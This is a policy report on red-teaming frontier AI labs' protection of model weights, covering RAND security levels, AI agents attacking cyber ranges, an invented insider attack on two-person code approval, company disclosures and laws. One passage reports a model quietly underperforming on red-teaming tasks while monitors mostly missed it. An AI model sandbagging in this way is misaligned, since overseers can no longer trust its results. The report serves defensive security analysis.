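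Nobody outside the intelligence services knows exactly what a red team would have to do to imitate a state attacker faithfully. RAND's scores for what each class of attacker can do are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attack methods.

Testers don't have to obtain access the way a state would. A lab can give them an account, or control of a server, and have them test each layer as if the others had already been breached. This also gets more information from the same number of attempts. Suppose a lab has four layers and can run 40 attempts. If all 40 start from outside and fail, the upper bound on the chance of a complete theft is 7%, at 95% confidence. If ten attempts start at each layer instead and all fail, the upper bound on the chance of getting through any given layer is 35.4%, using a stricter calculation so that all four bounds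 hold together at the same confidence. But a thief has to get through all four layers, so the bound on a complete theft is 0.354⁴, or 1.6%, provided that the layers are independent.

Extra access can't replace skill at the layer under test, though, because a private team can use only the techniques it knows. The reply therefore answers much of the objection for defences whose strength depends little on the attacker's ingenuity, such as a cable's physical limit on data speed, but it is much less convincing for complicated software. Even a long series of failed private attacks can't establish that a lab meets SL5, although a successful one can show that it doesn't.

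### Why results go out of date

A red team attacks the systems that exist at the time. Afterwards, engineers add servers, researchers install new tools and suppliers change their software. Security updates alone make a large difference. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026. He added that large technology providers were fixing hundreds in a single update. A lab that installs these fixes promptly is safer than it was when the test ended, but a lab that delays is less safe, because attackers can study each public fix to learn what it repaired.

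Attackers have also become stronger, largely because of AI. According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, so AISI then built harder ranges, ending with Zero Energy.

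Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research systems, protected by measures including a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI did not deliberately include an attack route. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Without further instructions, they formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built their own tools.

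GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. By the same reasoning as for failures, this puts its true success rate at 78% or more. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

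The result depends on the conditions of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody to respond to alerts, and one Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the runs did not fully test the outer defences. Other conditions may have made the task harder than a real attack. The network had no employees to deceive and none of the neglected old systems that real companies accumulate. Zorz also notes AISI's view that a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

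Zero Energy held no model weights, so the result doesn't show that an AI agent could steal a frontier model from a lab. But it does weaken older evidence that a lab is safe. RAND's OC1 attacker is an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000, which would pay for five runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. The amateur would need a model that strong without its safeguards, which is still a real obstacle. But OpenAI (2026) rates even GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and says the model can find previously unknown flaws with the right tools and access. In 2024, mainly well-funded attackers had that skill.

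Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic so far. In early November 2026, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software designed for red teams, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and the weaknesses they exploited were all familiar. A lab therefore has less time than it once did to fix a known flaw before somebody finds it.

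A result has no fixed expiry date, but it would be sensible for a lab to stop relying on a pass after a major change to how it stores or uses its weights, or when new models do much better on the hardest cyber ranges. By that rule, a pass from April 2026 had lapsed by December because models had improved, even if the lab had changed nothing. Results for a hardware limit on outgoing data last longer, because the limit doesn't weaken when attackers get better at breaking into servers, though better compression would still shorten the time a theft takes.

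### AI agents as testers

A lab can use the same models to test itself. Human exercises are expensive. DOT&E put the cost of assessing one large military exercise at $400,000 to $800,000, though that includes planning, analysis and reporting as well as the red team, so it isn't directly comparable with the price of an AI run. At $168 a run, a lab could attack a replica of its network every day for a year for about $61,000, plus the cost of building the replica and having people study the results. It could also repeat the attack after every important change, which would help keep its results current.

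At that price, even 1,170 runs would cost less than $200,000. But the formula would overstate the assurance they provide, because runs of one model share its weaknesses. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy are better treated as the result of one tester than of many. A lab would learn more by using several models with different harnesses.

The best models still miss many flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%. If such an agent reported no flaws, it could still have missed many.

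An agent might also not be trying its best. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. A lab can check its testers, human or AI, by planting a few realistic flaws and counting how many they find. If they find only two of ten, their failure to find anything else is poor evidence of security. A high score is less conclusive, since planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

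AI agents can't carry a disk past a guard or notice that a side door doesn't close. They also need firm technical limits on where they can connect, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. For now, a lab would do best to run agents often on a replica of its systems and bring in people less often, for longer exercises on its live systems and buildings.

More testing helps only if labs can fix flaws as fast as testers find them. Dave Chismon of the NCSC has argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An AI agent might find a dozen flaws overnight, but staff still have to decide which servers they can take offline to fix them.

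## Turning findings into security levels and benchmarks

A lab improves its own security when it fixes the flaws a red team finds. The findings could also help other labs by correcting the benchmarks they follow. RAND based its benchmarks mainly on expert judgement, and red teams can show where the experts were wrong.

### From expert scores to benchmarks

RAND started with attackers and worked towards defences. It defined five attacker classes, listed 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights, and asked experts how feasible each attack was for each class, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with about SL1 security. For attacks that defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed that the company has that defence. An attack counts as a success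 if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take other attacks too.

The experts gave their own estimates, then commented on provisional scores and discussed them in workshops. Some gave ranges or general comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND disregarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attackers who had already carried it out several times.

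RAND then used the scores to help assign each defence to a security level. A defence against a particular attack enters the benchmark at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. If an attack scored 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 for OC1 to OC5, a defence against it would enter at SL3 and also apply at SL4 and SL5, because each level includes the ones below. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds of expert comments, without a strict formula, to allow for defences that affect one another and for general needs such as backup layers of defence.

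The scores cover how feasible an attack is, but not how well a proposed defence would stop it. The benchmarks depend on the experts' advice and existing security guidance for judging defences.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more security and others slightly less. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed fundamentally. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper benchmarks are therefore compromises between people with incompatible views. The experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones contribute most to security. RAND expects that its benchmarks will need correcting, and says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

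Red-team findings are especially useful for setting security levels and benchmarks because they include attacks the defenders never noticed. RAND warns that relying only on detected attacks would lead to underestimating the most advanced attackers.

### When a finding should change the benchmark

Most findings are a reason to change the lab's security rather than the benchmark. At the invented company Marrowby AI, for example, nobody read the transfer alert until Monday. RAND's SL2 benchmark already calls for qualified security staff to be available at all times, so Marrowby had failed to follow it. Other findings are a reason to change the benchmark.

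| What the testers found | What to change |
|---|---|
| The lab had not put a listed measure in place | The lab's defences |
| The lab had followed the wording of a measure, but in a weak form | The wording of the measure |
| The lab had applied every relevant measure properly, and the attack still worked | The list of measures: add one, or move one down from a higher level |
| The attack worked for a class of attacker that had scored 1 for it | The feasibility score, and then the level of the measures against that attack |

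To decide which row applies, a reviewer can classify the attack, identify the measure that failed or was missing, and estimate the weakest class of attacker that could repeat the attack. It makes sense to propose a revision only after these steps.

Suppose that in Marrowby's second scenario, a tester plays a dishonest researcher. Marrowby requires a second employee to approve new code before it runs on the weight interface. The tester persuades a colleague to run a script that secretly gives the tester control of the colleague's laptop. At 3 a.m., the tester proposes a change that lets the interface return pieces of the dummy model, then approves it from the colleague's laptop. The change takes effect at once, and by morning the tester has part of the dummy model. The tester has worked alone for five weeks and used no previously unknown software flaws.

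This attack belongs in RAND's category of compromising existing credentials and combines two methods from it, deceiving a person and expanding illegitimate access. The reviewer should record both because they require different defences. Training might have made the colleague more suspicious of the script, but it would not have stopped the approval system from accepting a hijacked laptop.

The two-person rule worked as Marrowby had designed it, since two employees' accounts were involved. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes a delay on code changes to counter this trick, but Marrowby had no such delay because it claims only SL3.

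There is another possible explanation, though. For sensitive interactions, the SL2 benchmark suggests hardware security keys, small devices that a person has to touch to confirm a login. Marrowby asked for the key once each morning and left the approval system open until the next day. Whether this met the benchmark depends on whether approving code is a sensitive interaction and whether one touch a day is enough.

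A retest can help separate the two explanations. Marrowby starts requiring a touch for every approval, and the tester tries again. The tester waits until the colleague is at work and sends the false request when the colleague expects a genuine one, and the colleague touches the key. The stricter rule has prevented approvals in the middle of the night, but the delay is still needed.

The weakest class of attacker that the evidence supports is OC3. The tester started with a researcher's account, as an insider would, and RAND puts insiders in OC3. An ordinary researcher might need help from an AI model to write the script. If that were too difficult, an OC3 crime group could still repeat the attack after stealing a researcher's login, as Marrowby's testers did in the first scenario. An OC2 attacker starts with no access, and the exercise doesn't show whether one person could take over two accounts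 in a few weeks.

The reviewer proposes moving the delay from SL4 to SL3, because under RAND's placement rule, a measure against an attack that OC3 can carry out belongs at SL3. The reviewer also proposes rewording the SL2 measure so that it clearly requires a touch for every approval. The feasibility score probably doesn't need to change. Deceiving staff is an old and common method, and experts in the later RAND study of algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered it feasible even for OC1 amateurs.

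A delay would slow down every lab aiming for SL3, and attackers could exploit the exception that engineers would want for urgent repairs. One finding at one company doesn't justify that. If red teams at five other labs tried the same trick and four succeeded, the case for moving the delay would be strong. If all five failed, the cause would more likely be something specific to Marrowby, such as laptops that let staff run any script.

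With enough results, labs could replace some of the guesswork in RAND's scores with measured success rates. For example, if nine of 12 teams succeeded at an attack, its success rate would be 75%. But RAND's scores assume a victim with about SL1 security, and a frontier lab should be harder to attack. Success rates at labs would therefore tend to be lower than the scores, so it would be better to record them separately for each security level.

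Red teams could also identify measures that contribute little. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes a list of recommended security controls, says that independent red teams can provide insight into both existing and planned defences. Honeypots would be a good measure to test, since many experts doubt that they work. A lab could have AI agents attack a replica of its network 20 times with honeypots and 20 times without, and compare how soon the defenders notice. If the honeypots made no difference, the lab would have a reason to spend the money on other defences against attackers of that kind.

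### Checklist claims and outcome claims

A lab could claim SL3 on the grounds that all SL3 measures are in place (a checklist claim) or that an SL3-grade team failed to reach its weights (an outcome claim), and either could be true without the other.

An auditor can verify a checklist claim one measure at a time, including measures that no red team had time to attack. But the claim is useful only if the list includes the measures the lab needs. Marrowby could have had every SL3 measure and still lost part of its dummy model, because the measure it needed was on the SL4 list. A lab may also focus on the list and neglect its own weaknesses, a risk that RAND acknowledges for any highly prescriptive framework. The Pentagon's tests in 2014 showed that high compliance can coexist with poor defence against red teams.

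Some of the wording is also loose. The SL3 benchmark requires "effective" honeypots, but two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a lab's honeypots are effective. The benchmark also requires a red-team exercise without specifying what result the lab has to achieve, so a lab could lose its dummy weights in the exercise and still meet that requirement.

An outcome claim covers the defences as they work together, including any the lab devised itself. This matters because a lab may reach the same goals by different means, as RAND accepts. But an outcome claim doesn't show why the team failed. Perhaps the lab lacks half the SL3 measures, and an unusually alert analyst recognised a strange login. A later attack could then succeed when that analyst is off duty. The claim also applies only to that team, the routes it tried and the systems that existed at the time.

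The most useful result for improving a benchmark is a lab that has every measure and still loses its dummy weights. Either the list is wrong or the lab has applied it badly, and the steps above can help show which. When a lab lacks several measures and the testers still fail to steal the weights, those measures may be unnecessary, or the testers may not have found the gaps. The lab should have the testers try again, attacking where the measures are missing.

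### Testing in the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 Standard as an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay adds guidance and fills in values that NIST leaves open, but doesn't replace the original controls. Version 0.1 covers ten of the catalogue's control families, such as access control and supply chain risk management. It doesn't cover the assessment, authorisation and monitoring family, which includes penetration testing and red-team exercises under control CA-8.

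Elsewhere, the draft requires labs to run exfiltration tests and check a sample of AI chips before accepting them, and it requires hardware developers to look for counterfeit parts. NIST's notes on these controls mention penetration testing as a possible technique, but the draft doesn't require a team to try to reach the weights.

The omission is probably temporary, because the first version covers only what labs have to plan years in advance, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues intend the full version to build on Impact Level 6, a set of US Department of Defense requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. Those requirements incorporate FedRAMP High, the strictest set of controls in the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. Cloudaware's *CA-8(2) Penetration Testing*, an entry in a software vendor's catalogue, lists red-team exercises among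 the FedRAMP High controls, so the full SL5 Standard should include them. RAND's SL4 benchmark also calls for compliance with FedRAMP High.

But the control sets almost no minimum standard. Its text, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *CA-8(2)*, requires an organisation to carry out red-team exercises that simulate attempts to compromise its systems, and lets the organisation define those exercises. A lab could comply by specifying two testers for one week. An overlay can set these details, and the SL5 draft already does so for other controls. For example, it requires labs to rescreen staff in the most sensitive jobs every 13 months. A later version could specify a red team's skills, its starting access and the minimum length of an exercise.

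NIST has a separate control, CA-8(1), for independent penetration testers. Open Security Architecture, an online copy of NIST's control catalogue, places it in the baseline for high-impact systems but shows no baseline for red-team exercises. ATO Pathways' *An OSCAL Control*, which reproduces NIST's explanation, says independent testers must have no conflict of interest in the development, operation or management of the systems they test. A firm that depends on the lab for most of its income might meet that definition if it had no part in building or running the systems.

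Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager certifies that the protected buildings meet the rules. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An outside team that tried to get into the buildings would provide some independent evidence, even without a government accreditor.

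There is a case for adding red-teaming to the standard soon. The task force that produced the draft wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Testing an SL5 facility requires people who have experience of state attacks and have passed deep vetting. If finding and vetting them takes more than six months, red-teaming needs to be planned in advance, as the buildings and chips do.

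### Testing in the insight levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their benchmarks for algorithmic insights in July 2026. They consulted 20 experts and used much the same method as the 2024 report on weights, but they also had the experts rate defences. The experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether a lab could mitigate it. The researchers combined these answers into five-point scores, then compared the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences to get "gap scores". A gap suggested that a security level was too weak or too strong.

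Gap scores address something the 2024 scores left out, but they are still opinions. If 18 of 20 experts say a crime group could carry out an attack, that doesn't mean the attack would succeed 90% of the time. Red-team results could replace some of these ratings. For example, if experts rated the barriers between research teams as strong but testers crossed them in three of four exercises, the barriers would deserve a lower rating.

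The level 4 benchmark for insights has the most detailed process for handling findings. The lab divides its secrets into compartments, each with its own files, systems and authorised staff, and commissions an independent assessment of every compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call for red-team exercises at this level. The assessors look for ways around the boundaries between compartments, such as wrong settings or access that someone forgot to remove. The lab then documents and prioritises the findings and tracks the repairs, which are tested in a reassessment. This process is good for improving the lab's security, but it has no step for correcting the benchmark. The benchmarks for insights, like the 2024 benchmarks, are not meant as a compliance checklist.

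A red team also needs a different kind of target for insights, because someone can steal an insight by memorizing it. The lab could plant a false training recipe with a distinctive error. The testers would succeed if they could describe the error, whether they found it in a file, overheard it or got a researcher to talk about it. Labs at level 4 already plant altered versions of sensitive documents to trace leaks, so the preparation would be similar.

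Tests like these could inform a disagreement among the experts over measures such as soundproofing. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether such measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The case for soundproofing would be stronger if a private team could follow a meeting from outside the building, but a failed attempt would leave the question open, because a state has better equipment.

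### Sharing findings without helping attackers

A detailed finding is useful to thieves as well as to other labs. If Marrowby published how its tester got past the two-person rule, every lab with the same rule would be at greater risk until it changed its system. If Marrowby kept the finding secret, the other labs would have to discover the weakness themselves, and nobody would have a reason to move the delay to SL3.

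According to NIST's notes on supplier reviews, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, it may be appropriate or even required to share results with other organisations under the relevant agreements. The notes don't set up a way to do this.

Labs could share findings anonymously. CISA has published detailed accounts of its red-team exercises without naming the organisations it attacked, and a 2025 analysis of British bank tests pooled the results to show which weaknesses were common. Anonymity is harder for frontier labs because there are so few of them. If five labs contribute, a lab reading another's finding has a one in four chance of guessing its source. A single detail in the finding, such as an unusual chip, could reveal which lab it came from.

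One way to reduce both problems is to give each audience only what it needs. For Marrowby's finding, the arrangement might look like this.

| Who receives it | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Marrowby and its testers | The full route, with logs | Immediately |
| Security teams at other labs | An insider who controls a colleague's laptop can defeat two-person approval, even if each approval needs a key. A delay gives staff time to notice | After Marrowby's repair, or after 30 days at the latest |
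| The organisation that maintains the benchmark | The attack category, the missing measure, the attacker class, the tester's starting access and time, and the retest result | At the same time as the other labs |
| The public | The number of findings in each category across all labs | Once a year |

If the weakness were in software that several labs buy, the supplier would also need to know at once. The shared collection should never contain full routes into labs, since anyone who broke into it could use them to get into several labs.

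Removing details makes a warning less useful to the other labs. If they learned only that "an attacker compromised credentials", they would not know what to fix. The warning has to be specific enough for a lab's own testers to try the attack, which means a capable thief who obtained it could try the attack too.

### Making results comparable

Labs also need to record results consistently. *Critical Control 20*, an older guide to penetration tests and red-team exercises, advises organisations to devise a scoring method so that they can compare results over time. Comparing labs is harder because their tests differ in many ways. According to NIST's description of penetration testing, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a test can measure how well a system resists attack only within set limits on time, resources and skill.

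Suppose two testers attack one lab for three weeks and fail. At a second lab, ten testers with the same starting access reach the dummy weights after 14 weeks. The first lab withstood only six person-weeks of work and the second nearly 140, yet a pass-or-fail score would rank the first as safer. The first lab might have been breached in the seventh person-week or held out longer than the second, and the test can't show which.

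A useful score would include the red team's effort as well as the outcome. It would also record the class of attacker the team imitated, the access it started with, how far it got and when the defenders noticed. Labs could then limit their comparisons to similar tests.

Any score that affects a lab's reputation also gives the lab a reason to hire weaker testers. One safeguard is to publish the score together with the share of planted flaws that the testers found.

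## What companies disclose and what governments require

No AI company appears to have published a score of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also do not appear to have published the result of any outside team's attempt to reach their weights. Real thefts also offer little evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Ten months later, a break-in at Fireworks AI exposed incomplete weights belonging to a few customers.

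### What five companies tell the public

Anthropic has given the most detail about outside testing. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, which included working with a range of outside red teams and penetration testers, simulating dishonest insiders and compromised software suppliers, and red-teaming its physical security. When it activated the safeguards in May 2025, Anthropic reported that outside experts were simulating attacks on the company and that earlier third-party audits had led to important suggestions for improving the design. It also planned to bring in such experts more often. It did not disclose how long the attacks lasted, what access the testers started with or whether they got near the weights.

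The attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop matter as much as the tests. ASL-3 does not cover insiders who can reach the weights, states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic broadened the exclusion for insiders, which had explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it put the employees best placed to steal a model outside the standard's scope.

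Anthropic now also publishes risk reports every three to six months. The August 2026 report still leaves sophisticated insiders and the most capable states out of scope, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page document. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop such attackers. It listed ten controls, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, but redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The redactions may be sensible, but readers can't tell whether the caveats are minor exceptions or large gaps.

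Anthropic also expects weight theft to become harder to prevent because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, attackers are improving faster than defences, and each restriction on legitimate access to a model makes stealing it more attractive. If Anthropic is right, old test results will lose value even faster.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two kinds of outside review, neither of which involves an attack. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, without judging the outcome. Outsiders may also review a risk report, with access to nearly all the redacted text. Anthropic has to arrange this second review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it or if a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, a threshold that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as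 very high. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not asked for a review of the August report, and he thinks it should next time. A reviewer could judge whether the six hidden caveats are serious, but would not find out whether anyone could exploit them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is less specific. It states that the company validates its security controls through "internal and external assessments", and lists red-teaming, penetration testing, automated scans and compliance audits without saying which ones outsiders carry out. OpenAI could do all its red-teaming in-house and bring in outsiders only for the audits. The framework also does not disclose who the testers are, which attackers they imitate or what they found.

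In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite followed the Hugging Face attack and a finding that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI promised that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model's capabilities. Those tests would show how well Astra can attack others, but would not assess OpenAI's protection of the model.

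Google DeepMind ties its security plans to RAND's levels, but Nevo thought the plans too weak. In his essay for IFP, a US think tank, he pointed out that DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. He also criticised OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures at a comparable threshold. OpenAI's 2026 framework does list measures, such as encryption and approval by several people, but it names no security level.

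Meta and xAI made shorter statements in their 2025 frameworks. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and exfiltration as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI claimed its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing. A red team could refute xAI's claim by stealing a dummy model, but the same theft would not refute Meta's promise, because Meta could reply that a better defence would have cost too much.

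| Company | Attackers it claims to stop | Outside testing it describes | Published result of an outside attempt on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, corporate spies and insiders without access to weights | Regular simulated attacks by outside experts; no interval or starting access given | None known |
| OpenAI | No class of attacker named | Red-teaming and penetration testing, possibly by outsiders; no interval or starting access given | None known |
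| Google DeepMind | Professional opportunists, under the SL2 plan Nevo criticised | None known | None known |
| Meta | No class of attacker named in 2025 | None known | None known |
| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers, as of 2025 | None known | None known |

A company with "none known" in the last column may still have commissioned excellent tests and kept the results private. It also has no agreed standard to report against. The July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* notes that nobody has yet written general specifications for elite red-teaming of AI companies. It ranks writing them second among its priorities for cost-effectiveness, and warns that companies often give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to enforce repairs.

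### How the companies' promises score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the promises 12 companies make in their safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The criteria for protecting weights belong to a group called risk treatment, which also covers safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The median score for the whole group was 21%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54%, more than double the median.

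Stelling and colleagues graded companies on what they had written, which may differ from what they do. A lab with strong but secret defences would score badly. The researchers also checked whether commitments existed, not how good they were, so a promise of red-teaming might earn credit whether the company meant two testers for a week or ten for four months. But the scores do show how little outsiders can hold the companies to. Many of the promises contain phrases such as "as appropriate", and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might have checked that the testing happened.

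The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Anthropic did explain a large change it made in February 2026, after the study. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry, but it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its own models.

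Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause to improve their security while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a real problem that no single company can solve, so a voluntary policy is unlikely to get any lab to reach SL4, or to pay for a red team that could test it, while competitors do less.

### How much assurance an audit gives

An outside auditor could check a company's promises without publishing its secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would cover a whole company, including its protection against model theft, and would use AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how far outsiders can rely on the conclusions. Unlike RAND's security levels, which measure the strength of the defences, AALs measure confidence in the audit, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that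 a lab has poor security.

| Level | What it means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | The best current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
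| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A red-team exercise does not fit neatly into one of these levels. Suppose an outside team copies Marrowby's dummy weights to its own server. The team can confirm for itself that the copying worked, because it has the file, but it relies on Marrowby's word that the real weights have the same protection as the dummy. If the team accepts Marrowby's word without checking, a failed attack probably supports a claim only at about AAL-1. To get closer to AAL-2, auditors could compare the two files' permissions and storage themselves, interview the engineers and examine what the exercise's scope left out.

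Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings be withdrawn automatically when those conditions change. For a test of weight security, one condition might be that the lab keeps its weights in the same data centre. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get a full report, while the public would get a summary.

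### Three different legal duties

A law can require a company to describe its security, let an auditor check it, or let testers attack it. A company can meet the first requirement by publishing a document. An auditor can confirm that the document is accurate without learning whether a thief could get in, so only the third requirement tests the defences against an attack.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating security directly. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It also requires "adversarial testing" of the model, which a company could do by asking the model dangerous questions, without anyone testing the security of the network that holds the weights.

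The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is more detailed. Signatories must define the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside attackers without state backing. They must then obtain assurance that their defences meet this goal, through methods such as independent external security reviews and red-teaming. Of the rules covered here, this comes closest to requiring red-teaming. However, the code doesn't specify the size of the red team, its starting access or the length of the exercise, and signatories may use different measures if they achieve the same objective. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

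California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure and doesn't require anyone to test how well model weights are protected. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents to meet this requirement, and OpenAI's also serves as its public summary for the EU code.

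A description can still have some legal force. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, though they found it unclear what would count as a violation. The law may discourage precise promises, because a company that promised an outside red-team exercise every year and never held one could be fined, while one that promised red-teaming "as appropriate" would face much less risk.

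New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

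| Rules | Duty to describe security | Duty to be audited | Duty to be attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in documents for regulators | No regular outside audit | No; the required adversarial testing is of the model |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Yes, to regulators, with a public summary where needed | Independent security reviews are among the listed methods | Red-teaming is among the listed methods, with no minimum strength |
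| California SB 53 | Yes, publicly | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, publicly, from 2027 | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, publicly, from 2027 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Not as a separate duty |

An Illinois audit could become more demanding if auditors refuse to accept a lab's claims about weight security without evidence from a red team, such as the full report of the latest exercise and proof that the lab fixed the problems found. But an auditor who only checks that a lab follows its own framework would have no reason to object if the framework commits the lab to very little. European banks face a stricter rule, since authorities can order them to undergo a simulated attack at least every three years.

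The laws also differ in what public authorities would learn from a real theft, though both rely on the company noticing it. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The EU code has signatories report the exfiltration of weights within five days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

### A proposal for government red teams

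Under Banerjee and Aarne's plan, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies would set up a red-teaming programme, and the US government would pay for it. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' training data, computing clusters and development systems. In separate exercises, private machine-learning security firms would try to corrupt models on test equipment.

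The programme would grow in three steps:

- In the pilot, one or two major AI companies would volunteer, so that the testers could work out their methods and build trust.
- In the second year, two or three more volunteers would join.
- By the third year, taking part could become mandatory for frontier developers that hold federal contracts above a certain value or that the government designates as critical infrastructure.

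The results would be classified, but participating companies would receive anonymised lessons. By its second year, the programme would cover three to five companies, which could be most of the frontier AI companies in the United States.

The plan targets sabotage rather than weight theft, but a theft goal would be easy to add. A team that has broken into a computing cluster to tamper with a model is already close to the weights, and the company could plant a dummy file there for the team to steal.

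Banerjee and Aarne hope that red-team exercises at AI companies would create pressure for reform before a real attack does. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified Department of Defense exercise in which an NSA red team defeated American defences with publicly available tools. The results alarmed officials enough to start the process that eventually produced US Cyber Command.

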